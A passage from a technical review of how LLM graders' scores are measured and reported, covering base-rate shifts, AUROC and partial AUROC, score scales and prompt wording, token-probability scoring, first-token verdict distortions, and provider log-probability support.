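|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, tuned on the balanced set | 50 | 380 | 0.21 |
| Verdict at 0.5 | 40 | 190 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 0 | 0.75 |

The threshold that was best on the balanced set is now the worst of the three. Users can switch to 0.70 if they have graded scores, but those with only verdicts have to accept almost five false alarms for every true positive. Five negatives are far too few to show that a threshold of 0.70 causes no false alarms, but F1 would still be 0.61 if that threshold flagged 2% of the 950 negatives.

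The meaning of each score changes too. When the base rate drops from 50% to 5%, the odds that an answer is positive shrink by a factor of 19. An answer with a calibrated score of 0.95 had odds of 19 to 1 before the drop and has even odds after it, so its score should now be 0.5.

Changes in the base rate can also produce false improvements. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), positive cases were more common in the test population than in the data used for fitting, which gives an advantage at a fixed threshold of 0.5 to a model that flags more cases. On diabetes data, the new method seemed to improve F1 by 0.089, with a confidence interval well above zero. The gain disappeared once the researchers also tuned the baseline's threshold on the original data, and AUROC had shown no improvement. Comparing a reasoning grader with a non-reasoning one at 0.5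 carries the same risk, because reasoning can change how many items a grader flags.

Users who don't know the new base rate can't estimate it just by counting the grader's verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulates a grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, it accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of them. Someone who knows both acceptance rates can recover the true share as (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50. This works even if the labelled data had a different share of right answers, as long as the two acceptance rates stay the same. They may change if the new answers are harder to judge.

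Estimating the base rate from unlabeled scores is riskier. *Just Ask Jev* tried a standard method that alternates between estimating the base rate and adjusting the scores to it. When the method started from a base rate of 0.5, its F1 on 18 of the 31 benchmarks was no better than that of flagging everything. When it started from the average rate across benchmarks, this happened on 15.

### Strict limits on false alarms

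Full AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of detecting network attacks, where normal connections can outnumber attacks by more than 1,000 to 1. With a million normal connections and 1,000 attacks, a false positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms. If operators can accept a rate of at most 0.01%, then 99.99% of the area under the curve comes from thresholds they will never use.

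Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures performance at one usable threshold. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) notes that antivirus companies like this measure. But it depends on very few negatives. With 200 negatives and a 1% limit on the false positive rate, the three highest-scoring negatives determine the threshold.

Partial AUROC is less sensitive to single items because it covers a range of thresholds. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a maximum false positive rate α, divided by α so that a perfect grader gets 1. Without ties, it equals the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative from the highest-scoring share α of negatives. In the ten-item example with α = 0.2, only the negative at 0.65 counts. Three of the five positives outscore it, so partial AUROC is 0.60. After the cut to two values, four positives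 tie with it and one falls below, so partial AUROC drops to 0.40. Random guessing gives α/2, or 0.10 here, compared with 0.5 for full AUROC.

The range of false positive rates used for partial AUROC can start above zero. *Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (2016) defines partial AUROC between any two false positive rates and gives an example in which one scoring function has the higher full AUROC, but another has the higher partial AUROC between rates of 10% and 20%.

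Full AUROC can also rise while recall at a strict limit on the false positive rate falls. Suppose one grader ranks 40% of the positives above every negative and the rest no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.70, and its recall is at least 40% at a false positive rate of 1%. A second grader ranks 2% of the negatives above every positive and makes no other mistakes. Its AUROC is 0.98, but its recall at the same false positive rate is zero.

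Reasoning had a similar but milder effect on the hallucination detector Lynx-8B. In Chegini and colleagues' curves, the detector performs better with reasoning overall but worse at false positive rates below 1%.

Some teams have a fixed amount of time for review instead of a limit on false alarms. Gulati and Wunder show how AUROC relates to this use. If b is the share of items the reviewers are looking for, and recall is averaged over every possible review budget from 0% to 100%, then:

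Average recall = b/2 + (1 − b) × AUROC

AUROC gives a review budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%, although few teams could review 80% of their items. For Qwen's answers on GSM8K, a probe trained on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.858, slightly below the 0.873 of its token probabilities, but the difference was within the margin of error. When reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, however, the probe found 40.2% of the mistakes and the token probabilities found 30.8%. A perfect ranking would have found 62%, because there were more mistakes than answers they could check.

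### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should first state what the score is and how finely the evaluator recorded it. Gondara and colleagues recommend reporting the exact wording of the scoring format, the rule for choosing the output, the share of outputs that the evaluator could read as a score, and how often two random items tie. The share of scores near 0 and 1 is also useful, but it can't replace the tie rate, as Qwen's results show.

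Some common measures of agreement hide ties. Kendall's τ compares the order of pairs in two rankings, and its variant τ-b adjusts for ties by dividing by a smaller number. Suppose the correct order of three answers is a, b, c, and a grader accepts a and b but rejects c. τ-b is 0.82, while τ-a, which makes no adjustment, is 0.67. A user who wants the best answer still has to choose between a and b at random. In Gondara and colleagues' tests, the accept-or-reject format had the highest τ-b for two of the three graders, even though it left the most ties.

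The other figures depend on what the grader is for:

- For ranking, report class AUROC with half credit for ties, and recall at the review budget the team can afford. If several items tie at the cutoff, give the average result of choosing among them at random.
- For an alarm, report recall at the highest acceptable false positive rate, together with the number of negatives behind it. With 100 negatives, a limit of 1% allows a single false alarm.
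- For F1, choose the threshold on separate data, and do so for every grader in the comparison. Report the base rate and the F1 from flagging everything.
- For scores that users will read as probabilities, add the Brier score and a comparison of scores with observed frequencies, since AUROC can't detect overconfidence.
- For picking one of several answers, report how often the grader finds the best one and how much it improves on random choice. Test it on answers of similar quality. Adding deliberately bad answers to the GPT-5 test raised the correlation with the reference from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, with no change in the grader.

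## Do the wording and the scale bring middle values back?

A user can get middle values from most graders by changing the request, for example by offering a verdict for unclear cases or asking for a number from 0 to 100. These values are useful only if they separate items that really differ, because a grader can also produce them by default or at random.

Labelled items can be used to check whether the new score differences are informative or random. Suppose a grader gives 200 answers a 0.9 probability of being bad, and 180 of them are bad. A new wording gives half of these answers 0.85 and the other half 0.95, which produces the same histogram whether or not the split tracks quality. If the split is random, the Brier score for the group rises from 0.0900 to 0.0925, and AUROC within the group stays at about 0.5, because AUROC already counted each tie as half. If 85 of the 100 answers at 0.85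 are bad and 95 of the 100 at 0.95 are bad, the Brier score falls to 0.0875 and AUROC within the group rises to 0.64.

This test involves scoring the same labelled items with both wordings and comparing AUROC. Resampling the items many times shows how uncertain the difference is, and running the old wording twice shows how much the scores change by chance. The Brier score suits only wordings that ask for a probability, so it doesn't suit quality grades such as 3 out of 5. Anyone who tries ten wordings should confirm the best one on new items.

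### A verdict for mixed evidence

The graders in Xu's study often ignored the "conflicting" verdict, and how often depended on the prompt. They checked 285 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset with evidence and labels from human annotators. The evidence pointed both ways for 150 claims, was insufficient for 35, and clearly supported or refuted the other 100. Graders could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting". Every grader received the annotators' evidence, so a failed search can't explain a one-sided verdict.

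The full prompt strongly encouraged the verdict "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for this verdict, warned against reducing them to "refutes", and gave three examples that were all judged "conflicting". A reduced version kept only a definition and the warning. A neutral version gave only the four labels and a short explanation of each. The table shows how often graders gave a one-sided verdict on the 150 mixed claims.

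| Grader | Full prompt | Definition and warning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 34% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 62% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 47% | 59% |

A definition and a warning were enough to bring middle values back for the first two models, but they made almost no difference for gpt-oss-120b without the list and the examples.

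The extra "conflicting" verdicts seem to carry information, though some are false. The paper contradicts itself about when false "conflicting" verdicts are rarer, giving the neutral prompt in one passage and the full prompt in another. The first is more plausible, because a prompt that encourages "conflicting" verdicts less should produce fewer of them, both correct and false. If that reading is right, the full prompt led GPT-5.6 Terra to give 51 fewer one-sided verdicts on the 150 mixed claims and 9 more false "conflicting" verdicts on the 100 clear ones. For Mistral Small 4, the figures are 57 and 15.

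The labels are uncertain. When two people reviewed 20 of the claims, one judged that three should count as conflicting, and the other chose two different ones. Verdicts also vary with the hosting service. When gpt-oss-120b was run through two services, its verdicts matched on only 78% of claims, and its rate of one-sided verdicts on mixed claims was 48% through one and 39% through the other.

Xu also checked whether gpt-oss-120b's token probabilities showed the uncertainty missing from its verdicts. In the first attempt, the grader had to answer with a single letter. The main alternatives to that letter were punctuation marks and word fragments, while the other three verdict letters each had a probability below one in ten billion. In the second attempt, Xu kept the normal output format and read the probabilities at the start of the verdict word. Across 279 responses, the chosen verdict always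 had a probability of at least 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the grader gave a one-sided verdict on a mixed claim, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens.

The output format explains this result. Xu turned built-in reasoning off or set it to the minimum, but the format still required one to three sentences of reasoning before the verdict. Those sentences had already determined the verdict, so a near-zero probability for "conflicting" at the verdict word doesn't show that the model never considered it.

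Stated confidence was slightly more informative. In a panel of three older models, it averaged 0.90 for one-sided verdicts on mixed claims and 0.93 for correct verdicts on clear ones. Rejecting one-sided verdicts with a confidence below 0.90 removed 12 of the 28 mistakes on mixed claims, but also 13 of the 78 correct verdicts on clear ones.

### Changing only the numbers

Kim and colleagues' comparison of thirteen numerical scales also shows how much changing only the scale moves individual scores. On average across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of GPT-5-mini's scores differed from those on the 0-to-5 scale by more than 10 points out of 100, and 5.7% by more than 20. The share differing by more than 10 points was highest on the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, at 24.0%. Scores moved more on tasks that call for judgement, such as rating writing, than on tasks with checkable answers (19.9% against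 11.8%).

Rounding to a whole number on a 0-to-5 scale can shift a score by at most 10 points, so it doesn't explain the larger differences. Chance may explain some of them, but the main results don't include a second run on the same scale to check this.

Graders' preference for particular numbers explains much of the rest. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum to 78.9% of the answers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave to 58.5% of them. That converts to 80 out of 100, which looks like a lower rating but was mostly an artefact of the scale. When the prompt explicitly reserved the maximum for a fully correct or excellent answer, GPT-5-mini gave 7.2 to 95.4% of the answers to MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The share of scores that differed from the reference by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%.

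A grader can still rank answers well when its scores shift this much. Kim and colleagues measured class AUROC on science and maths questions, where they could check the answers independently. Gemma-3-4B reached 0.875, although 88% of its scores moved by more than 10 points between the 0-to-5 and 0.74-to-1.48 scales. GPT-5.4 reached 0.934, and only 12.7% of its scores moved that far. These figures compare graders, so they don't show which scale ranks answers best.

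*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tested the order more directly, on solutions to research-level maths problems. Two other prompts changed the scores that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models gave on a scale from 1 to 10, but the rankings correlated above 0.9 across prompts. Each score was an average of 64 runs, so single runs may agree less. The spread also depended on the model. The GPT-OSS graders used much of the scale, while Qwen3-235B put most of its scores near 10.

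A finer scale also doesn't make a model use more of it. Dai and Wang (2026, *Beyond 0–100*, also published as *Rescaling confidence*) asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were correct. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't spread the ratings out either, as the middle 90% of each model's ratings covered only 3% to 7% of the range.

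A scale from 0 to 20 lowered ECE for all six models, for example from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Dai and Wang also report that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on this scale. However, their measure counts answers above a cutoff of 0.9 or 0.95. Only one value on a 0-to-10 scale is above 0.9, compared with ten on a 0-to-100 scale, so part of the difference may come from where the cutoff falls. ECE can also improve just because an overconfident model states lower numbers, even if the ranking of its answers by confidence doesn't change.

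*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed most closely with people on a 0-to-5 scale. Six models and twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed and the models' reasoning mode off. The intraclass correlation between the two groups' average scores, which is 1 when the scores are identical, was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. The paper recommends 0 to 5, but the differences are small and depend on the task. The 0-to-100 scale did best on sentence similarity and the 0-to-10 scale on open-ended questions, though each task had only 25 items.

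Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, compared three-, five- and seven-point scales for rating conversations. They estimated each item's quality from four slightly different versions of the prompt, then calculated reliability, the share of variation in those estimates that was not due to measurement error. Reliability was between 0.57 and 0.87 with three points and between 0.90 and 0.95 with five. Seven points brought no consistent further gain. More detailed instructions made scores steadier when the prompt contained typos or synonyms, but barely improved reliability. A grader with a stable bias can also have high reliability, so the gain from five points still needs checking against labels.

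### What pass or fail hides

Developers often reduce a grader's judgement to pass or fail before they use it as a training reward. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, analyses what this hides. The analysis treats each verdict as the result of comparing an unreported score with a fixed pass mark t. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

Pass rate = Φ((μ − t)/σ)

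Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A mean 1 point above the pass mark with a standard deviation of 1 gives a pass rate of 84%, and so does a mean 2 points above it with a standard deviation of 2. Every score is twice as far from the pass mark in the second case, but none has crossed it, so no verdict changes.

Adding a "partly met" grade that starts 1 point below the pass mark distinguishes the two cases, because the share of answers in the lowest grade is 2.3% in the first and 6.7% in the second. Two known marks give two equations, which are enough to solve for μ and σ. Cole proves a version for several criteria at once and concludes that three grades are enough to rule out this kind of hidden stretching.

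The proof is about the distribution of scores over a whole set of answers. It doesn't mean that three grades are enough to rank individual answers, since answers with the same grade tie.

Cole tested the idea on answers to maths and science problems that a small Qwen model wrote during training. A larger Qwen model graded them on seven criteria. Cole fitted the bell-curve model to the grades, then stretched the scores on one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5 around the pass mark. None of the 14 stretches changed the pass-or-fail results. With three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 answers detected each stretch in at least 96.5% of simulations. The test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which real users wouldn't have.

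The model's assumptions held only partly. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the model predicted the changes during training less accurately than assuming no change would have. On the maths and science problems, the estimated marks drifted, although the proof requires them to stay fixed.

Some changes can't be detected on any scale. If a model learns a persuasive style that raises scores on every criterion in the same proportions as a real improvement would, the grades can't distinguish the two. Cole constructed two sets of scores with identical grades in every combination of the seven criteria, although their implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Only outside evidence, such as correct answers, can reveal the difference.

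### Five ways to ask

The wording also decides which quantity the grader reports.

| Wording | What the answer measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it unsafe?" | A verdict | All items with the same verdict tie |
| "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that this is unsafe?" | A probability | The model repeats a few favourite numbers |
| "How many of 100 such cases would be unsafe?" | The share of unsafe cases in a group | The score describes the group and not the item |
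| "Which of these described levels fits?" | A degree | The model never uses some of the levels |
| "Make the case for each side, then score" | Whatever the final question asks for | Clear cases also move to the middle |

*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compares the question "What is the probability that the statement is true?" with a request for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely that estimate is. If a grader gives 95% a weight of 0.6, 80% a weight of 0.3 and 40% a weight of 0.1, with no weight on the other two, the weighted mean is 85%. Averaging almost guarantees a wider variety of scores than the numbers the model usually gives, whether or not the weights reflect real doubt, so the AUROC test is more important for this wording than for most.

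The right answer to the question about 100 such cases depends on what "such" means. If it means copies of the same message, the answer is 0 or 100. If it means messages on the same topic, the answer is the average risk of that topic, and a grader that gives this number to each message can no longer rank messages within the topic. The closest experiments don't test this use. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how often people make statements similar to a given one, and none of the answers was 1 or 100. The lack of extremes doesn't show better calibration, because the models were asked how common the statements were, not whether they were true.

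Describing a problem in frequencies also doesn't guarantee that a model reasons with them. Weak evidence for this comes from two conversations in *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations, Cognitive Biases* (2025), which gave Gemini and ChatGPT a probability puzzle and told them to use natural frequencies. ChatGPT calculated the probability by counting through 1,000 imagined cases. Gemini mentioned 100 scenarios, then went back to percentages and reached the right conclusion through a faulty argument.

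Level descriptions seem to help most when they name things the grader can observe. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the five graders of a system called Jev scored essays on six traits. They were most accurate on cohesion, where the descriptions name specific linking devices, and least accurate on grammar, where the levels differ only in words such as "many", "some" and "minimal". With only six traits, other differences between the traits could explain this. In a separate test, the same graders rated the complexity of 90 responses and never used level 4 or 5 in 450 predictions, although 10 of the responses had a reference label of 4.

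Scores can cluster near the maximum even with a detailed rubric. The grader in *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) used established teaching rubrics but gave all the systems nearly the maximum on several criteria. Apollo Research's severity scale also had described levels but produced more middle scores, so the task and the model probably matter as much as the descriptions.

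Graders can also apply the same rubric with very different strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found two models whose rankings of essays agreed equally well with people's, but whose scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. For essays in English, the wording of the rubric also affected which graders were stricter. When a grader scored several qualities in one request, its overall impression influenced all the scores. Asking about each quality separately halved this effect.

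Asking graders for both sides of the case had mixed results. In one experiment, Xu had graders list the evidence for and against a claim, then gave them the list in a new conversation and asked for a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra's one-sided verdicts on mixed claims fell from 29% to 18%, but its false "conflicting" verdicts on clear claims rose from 9% to 20%, so much of its improvement came from choosing the middle option more often for all claims. gpt-oss-120b made a real gain, with one-sided verdicts falling from 48% to 39% and no increase in false "conflicting" verdicts. Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

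GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 still gave some one-sided verdicts on mixed claims, and in about two thirds of these the grader's own list contained evidence for the other side. Similarly, when Chegini and colleagues had a safety grader argue both sides, it recovered only a small part of the recall it had lost by reasoning.

A model that argues for only one side shouldn't supply the score. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debaters put their chance of winning at about 73% on average, although two opponents' chances can't add up to more than 100%.

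The lists of evidence may be more useful as a separate signal. In another run, Xu had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three graders in the older panel, break each claim into parts and mark whether the evidence supported or refuted each part. Xu then tested how well these marks and the graders' stated confidence predicted which of the panel's one-sided verdicts concerned mixed claims. On held-out claims, AUROC was 0.694 with confidence alone and 0.718 with the marks alone, and combining them raised it to 0.780.

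## Can a graded score be read from a single run?

Researchers have derived graded scores from three things a single run can produce besides the written score: the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) it could have written, the trace or analysis it often writes before the verdict, and the activations its layers compute. A user's options depend mainly on what the provider reveals and how many labelled examples the user has.

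### A mean over the possible scores

G-Eval, a grading method that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, made token probabilities a common source of scores. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the model first writes out the steps for evaluating a quality such as coherence, then rates the text from 1 to 5. The user averages the five possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one score the model wrote.

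Suppose the model has these probabilities just before it writes the score:

| Next token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The model would most likely write 4. The weighted sum is 0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.50 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.54. The five probabilities add up to only 0.90, so the weighted sum must be divided by 0.90 to get the mean, which is 3.93.

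Without that division, an answer loses points whenever the model puts some probability on starting with something other than a number. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, criticise G-Eval for leaving the division out, but the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes it. Two programs described as using G-Eval can therefore return different scores. The formula printed in *TrustJudge* takes exponentials of the probabilities themselves, so a model that was completely certain of a 5 would get a mean of 3.51. The accompanying text converts the probabilities to logits first, which avoids this problem if the logits are logarithms of the probabilities.

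*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) explains how to get the numbers from a commercial service:

1. Ask for the score only, and request the five most likely tokens at each position of the reply.
2. Go through the reply until a token contains a score. In "Score: 3", this is the fourth token, after the word, the colon and the space.
3. Keep the alternatives at that position that are valid scores, and count any missing score as zero.
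4. Turn the log-probabilities into probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1.

The reply has to be short, because if it mentions other possible scores before the final one, the program may stop at one of those instead.

Wang, Zhang and Choi's results showed that the mean can separate answers that get the same written score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) show how common such ties are in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They had twelve models rate a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. Most ratings were near the top of the scale. On a 10-point scale, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, but the large Qwen2.5 model and Selene-1, a model trained for grading, still gave the rejected answers averages between 7 and 8. On a 5-point scale, Llama's 70-billion-parameter model rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and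 gave both answers the same score in 42.5%. The 10-point scale reduced ties to 27.1%.

The team then tested what it calls Latent Judges, which take the score from the model's internal signals. One version uses the weighted mean on a scale from 0 to 10. Another uses the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether the answer is good. The table shows how often each method scored the better answer higher, averaged over ten benchmarks. The researchers broke ties between written ratings at random.

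| Grader | Written rating, 10 points (%) | Weighted mean (%) | Probability of "yes" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74 | 80 | 76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 | 80 | 75 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78 | 82 | 74 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 64 | 78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75 | 57 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76 | 71 | 80 |

The weighted mean helped three of the graders and harmed the three Qwen models. When the graders ranked 22 answers to the same prompt, Qwen3 14B's means had a negative correlation with the reference ranking, at −0.15. Girrbach and colleagues blame poorly calibrated output probabilities, but a simpler explanation may be tokenization. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so the score 10 starts with the token "1". Suppose a Qwen grader gives an excellent answer a 10 with probability 0.6, a 9 with 0.3 and an 8 with 0.1. The true mean is 9.5, but a program that reads only the next token calculates 0.6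 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.1. If the probabilities of 10 and 8 are swapped for a slightly worse answer, its true mean is 8.5 but the program calculates 7.6, so the worse answer gets the higher score. Llama and Phi-4 write 10 as one token, which fits the pattern in the table. A scale from 1 to 5 or 0 to 9 avoids the risk.

The probabilities of "yes" were mostly close to 0 or 1. This lowered their linear correlation with the reference ratings (0.52 for Phi-4, against 0.59 for its written ratings) but not their rank correlation. On the 22 answers, the rank correlation was 0.39 for Phi-4's "yes" probabilities and 0.38 for its written ratings.

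In this comparison, the models wrote detailed feedback before giving a written rating but answered with a single token for the other two methods, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out the feedback. The printed prompt for the 10-point scale also describes ten levels but limits the rating to a whole number between 1 and 5.

*TrustJudge* checks a model's scores against the same model's direct comparisons of two answers. With Llama-3.1-70B, the two disagreed on 23.3% of pairs when the model wrote whole-number scores, and on 14.9% when the researchers used mean scores on a finer scale. Part of this improvement comes simply from breaking ties. The study counts a tied score as a disagreement when one answer wins the comparison, so even breaking these ties at random would remove about half of these disagreements.

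### Before or after the reasoning

A user can turn reasoning off and read the score probabilities at the first token of the reply, but the score won't reflect anything that reasoning would have uncovered. If the user reads them after the grader has written its reasoning trace, the score depends on the particular trace it happened to write.

A single late reading is close to the average over all possible traces only if the expected score hardly varies between traces. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for grading image and video captions with GPT-4o, reports that this holds for its task. It doesn't hold for a grader whose traces reach opposite verdicts on the same item. Only repeated runs on a sample of items can show which case applies to a particular grader.

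### What a forced early reading distorts

Early reading assumes that the grader would have started its reply with a verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, tested what happens when that assumption is false. Five small open models chose the better of two answers, and the prompt ended with an instruction to reply with exactly one character. The researchers read the verdict in two ways. For the forced reading, they took whichever of the two permitted characters the model scored higher at the first position, even if the model would have written something else. For the other, they let the model write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if necessary, and looked for its conclusion in the text.

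Each pair of answers was shown to the grader in both orders, and the number of times the verdict flipped was counted. A flip means the grader chose the same position both times, even though the answers had swapped places. A grader that does this regularly has a position bias, which auditors want to measure.

The Llama and Phi models nearly always started with a permitted character. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, the three Qwen3 models failed to do so in at least one order on 12% to 49% of pairs when the characters were X and Y. Across all 924 such pairs, including some from tests with other characters, swapping the answers flipped the verdict on 89.7% with the forced reading and on 47.5% when the model could write. Random verdicts would flip on half. In 827 of the 829 forced flips, the verdict went to whichever answer came first.

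This bias barely shows up in accuracy. A grader that always picks the first answer is right in one of the two orders, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The models were close to guessing on these pairs anyway. Overall accuracy differed between the two readings by less than one percentage point in seven of ten test conditions, and by at most 6.7 points. A team that checks only accuracy could therefore miss the bias in forced readings.

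The study measured verdicts, but a graded score uses the same probabilities. If X has a probability of 0.004 and Y has 0.001, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives X a score of 0.8, even though the model had a 99.5% probability of writing something else. Recording the total probability of the permitted tokens before rescaling reveals this problem. For a choice between two answers, averaging each answer's scores across both orders also helps. If the first position gets 0.9 each time, each answer averages 0.5, which correctly indicates no preference.

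A reply that starts with a verdict can end with a different one. For each model, Villuri and colleagues checked 300 pairs on which the first token was a permitted character. Among the replies with a clear conclusion, the conclusion contradicted the first token in 5.5% of Qwen3-4B's replies, 5.4% of Phi-3.5-mini's, 2.8% of Qwen3-8B's and none of Llama-3.1-8B's.

How often a model starts with a verdict varies with the permitted characters and the task, so a rate from one study can't be assumed to hold in another. Qwen3-8B started with a verdict in both orders on 50.6% of JudgeBench pairs when the permitted characters were X and Y, and on 67.6% when they were 1 and 2. On LLMBar, a set of simpler instruction-following tasks, the rate was 100%. Villuri and colleagues suggest reading the first token and letting the model write only if that token isn't a verdict. This avoided 85.5% of the full replies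 but came with the contradictions described above.

The large distortion appeared in a single model family with at most eight billion parameters and with its thinking mode turned off. Starting the model's reply for it, as Chegini and colleagues did with their fixed output line, might prevent the distortion, but Villuri and colleagues didn't test this.

### Which providers reveal the probabilities

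Most closed reasoning models don't return token probabilities after they reason. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, a request must omit the token probability settings unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so they never return probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer "none", so they can return probabilities, but only when reasoning is off. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026.

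*VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Anthropic's Claude models provided no token probabilities as of March 2026. People who run an open-weight model themselves can read these probabilities at any point. In practice, reading them after the model has reasoned therefore requires an open-weight model.

Support for token probabilities can also be incomplete when reasoning is off. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the list of probabilities came back empty when the request required output in a fixed JSON format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers could get the chosen token's probability, but several GPT-5 models returned a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. One developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still saw the error with its mini version. The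 chosen token's probability is enough for a verdict with two options, since nearly all of the remaining probability belongs to the other option, but a weighted mean over five scores also needs the alternatives.

*Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) estimated the weights for G-Eval by running the grader 20 times and counting how often it gave each score. This works without access to the probabilities, but it takes 20 runs instead of one, and the weights can only be multiples of 0.05.

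### Consistency within the written analysis

Closed models still return a written analysis if the prompt asks for one. Qi and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, use that text to estimate how likely the grader's verdict is to be right. Their method, VERDI, is for graders that check a text against a source document. The prompt tells the grader to list the claims in the text, check each one, and combine the results into a verdict. A program then calculates three signals from the analysis:

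- Step-verdict alignment = steps whose conclusion agrees with the verdict / steps that reach a conclusion
- Claim-level margin = claims on the majority side / all claims
- Evidence grounding = share of the quoted text that appears in the source document, with longer quotes counting for more

A quote counts as present if at least 80% of its tokens match. The program also counts words, hedges such as "partially", negations and quotes. Logistic regression combines the seven numbers into a confidence score, using labelled examples to find the weights.

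In an example from the paper, a text claims that a job candidate has five years of Python experience, led a team of 12 and holds a cloud-computing certificate. The résumé supports the first and last claims but doesn't mention a team, so the grader marks the team claim as fabricated and answers NO. The claim-level margin is 2/3. The paper also reports an alignment of 2/3, but its own formula gives 1/3, because only one of the three steps supports NO.

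The low value is misleading here. The instructions require NO if even one claim is fabricated, so the verdict follows from the steps. For a text with nine true claims and one fabricated claim, a correct NO would have an alignment of only 0.1. Under such a rule, alignment can be a better indicator of which verdict the grader gave than of whether that verdict is right.

The measured results are nevertheless much better than those for token probabilities. The table shows correctness AUROC on three public test sets.

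| Test set | GPT-4.1-mini, token probability | GPT-4.1-mini, VERDI | GPT-5.4-mini, VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries of news articles) | 0.371 | 0.717 | 0.755 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.523 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| SciFact (claims checked against biomedical abstracts) | 0.511 | 0.910 | 0.798 |

Only GPT-5.4-mini used built-in reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini isn't a reasoning model and only wrote the analysis the prompt requested. Qi and colleagues ran three Qwen3.5 models with thinking mode off, so these also wrote only the requested analysis. VERDI reached 0.56 to 0.70 for them. The evidence for reasoning models therefore comes from one small model, which has no token probabilities to compare with.

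GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities were above 0.999 for 99.4% to 100% of the items, and Qi and colleagues conclude that a fitted mapping would have nothing to use in these scores. But the probabilities had an AUROC of 0.371 on SummEval, which means that wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher probabilities than right ones. A fitted mapping could reverse the order and raise the AUROC to 0.629, which is still below VERDI's. For the largest Qwen3.5 model on SummEval, reversing the order would raise the AUROC from 0.325 to 0.675, which is above VERDI's 0.637. The comparison favours VERDI because only VERDI could learn from labelled examples. However, the reversed order may not hold on other data.

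Simple word counts also account for much of VERDI's performance. On FEVER, the number of negations alone reached 0.718. When the researchers tested subsets of the signals on FEVER, the four counts reached 0.690, the three consistency signals 0.704, and all seven together 0.750. On the company's own data with GPT-4.1-mini, the counts alone did slightly better than the full set (0.843 against 0.832), but the counts did not transfer to other kinds of text.

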